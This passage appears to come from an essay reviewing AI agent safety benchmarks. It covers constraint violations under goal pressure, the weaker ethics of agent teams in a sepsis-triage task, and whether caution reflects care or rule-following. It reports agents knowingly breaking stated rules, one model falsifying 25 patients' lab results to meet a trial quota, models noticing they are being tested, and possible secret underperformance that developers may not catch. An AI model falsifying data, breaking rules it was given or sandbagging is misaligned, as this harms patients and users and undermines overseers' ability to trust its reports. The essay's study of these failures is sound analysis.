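When the user stated the same rule in the request, the agents broke it in only 4.7% of runs, or 8.5% under pressure. When the rule was in a document instead, its text had nearly always appeared in front of the agents before they broke it, so they had seldom overlooked it. The source of the rule made the difference. The people whose records were at risk had as much to lose in both versions, so an agent that acted mainly out of concern for them should have been about equally careful. Human employees also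 tend to pay more attention to their manager than to the staff handbook, though few people would attribute that to concern for those the handbook protects.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models from the big companies, including several from 2026. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify. Across all scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs. The rate of serious violations was 21% for GPT-5.5, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for Grok 4.20.

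Newer models were not reliably safer. Li and colleagues compared nine of them with their 2025 predecessors, and the rate of violations fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two of the changes were statistically significant, and both were increases, from 6% to 21% for GPT and from 40% to 63% for Grok. The researchers also asked each model to judge its own runs. Overall, the models rated about 83% of their own violations as unethical.

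Developers' own safety results are mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in realistic office settings, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos 5 as very low in June, but by September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

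None of these independent benchmarks covers the latest Claude models, which were released on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Agents in teams

A model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but gave less weight to ethics. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why.

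In one experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude models write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

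With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The synthetic test records included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed about 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results in one kind of team are evidently a poor guide to its results in another.

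The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer looked after its own piece of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system, to notice the danger to patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap in the news task, where the connection was clear for only one model.

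Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. This brought the teams' safety close to that of the single agents in nearly every case. The PETS Act similarly made emergency planners responsible for animals that individual rescuers had been free to ignore.

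This study used only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. But the result is a problem for Hinton's hope that caring AIs will protect people from other AIs. The danger to patients came from cooperative agents that each did their own job, in teams with no hostile agents.

### Choices made in a test

All these experiments measure what a model does, which is different from measuring affection. A low rate of harm may not reflect restraint either. When Jaipersaud and Creager's model had to discover a conflict by reading through a simulated mailbox, it seldom did harm, but mostly because it never reached the point of deciding whether to.

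A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and Simhi and colleagues noticed signs of this in some answers. It might then behave better than usual because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it concludes that the farm workers don't exist. According to Transformer, OpenAI admits that if GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Small changes in a situation can greatly change how models behave. Li and colleagues had models check experimental data in two nearly identical scenarios, and the models committed serious violations in 67% of runs when they were preparing a journal article but in under 5% when they were applying to renew a grant. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. Among four models that had also taken another test of harm to animals,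 the one that scored best on that test scored worst on *HarvestBench*, so a single score is weak evidence of a general disposition to care.

The pressures in these tests, such as an email about a deadline, are mild compared with war or famine, and the model loses nothing it needs if it misses the target. Failures are therefore more informative than successes. A model that harms people to meet a sales target would probably do so for something more important, but one that spares them might still harm them under much greater pressure.

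None of these tests covers the most distinctive danger of 1939, which was that owners killed their pets because they cared about them. All of them set people's welfare against another goal, such as profit, speed or the agent's own survival. To test for mercy killing, researchers could tell a model that a group of people faces terrible suffering, and vary how certain the forecast is and whether the people have said they want to live. They could then see whether the models that were kindest in other tests are the most willing to let these people die.

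### Care or rules

Claude Opus 4.7's clean record could come from concern for people, from training to follow rules, or from both. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in *ManagerBench* looks more like rule-following, because concern for people would not explain why it also protected furniture. At least in that test, the model did not need to care about people to protect them. It spared more people than any other model, and its caution held up best when the researchers told the models that only the goal mattered.

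This is some evidence for relying more on rules. But the rules in these experiments were only text that the agents had read, and many agents knowingly broke them. Like Julia's promise about her cat, such a rule depends on the willingness to keep it. A system that never gives the agent the dangerous tool would not depend on that willingness, and so would be more like a clinic that refuses to kill healthy animals.

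Developers use outside checks but don't rely mainly on them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls "the underlying alignment of the model" the main way to avoid harm and describes monitoring of the model's reasoning as an additional layer. People's safety would then depend mostly on the model's dispositions, whether those are affection or a habit of following rules.
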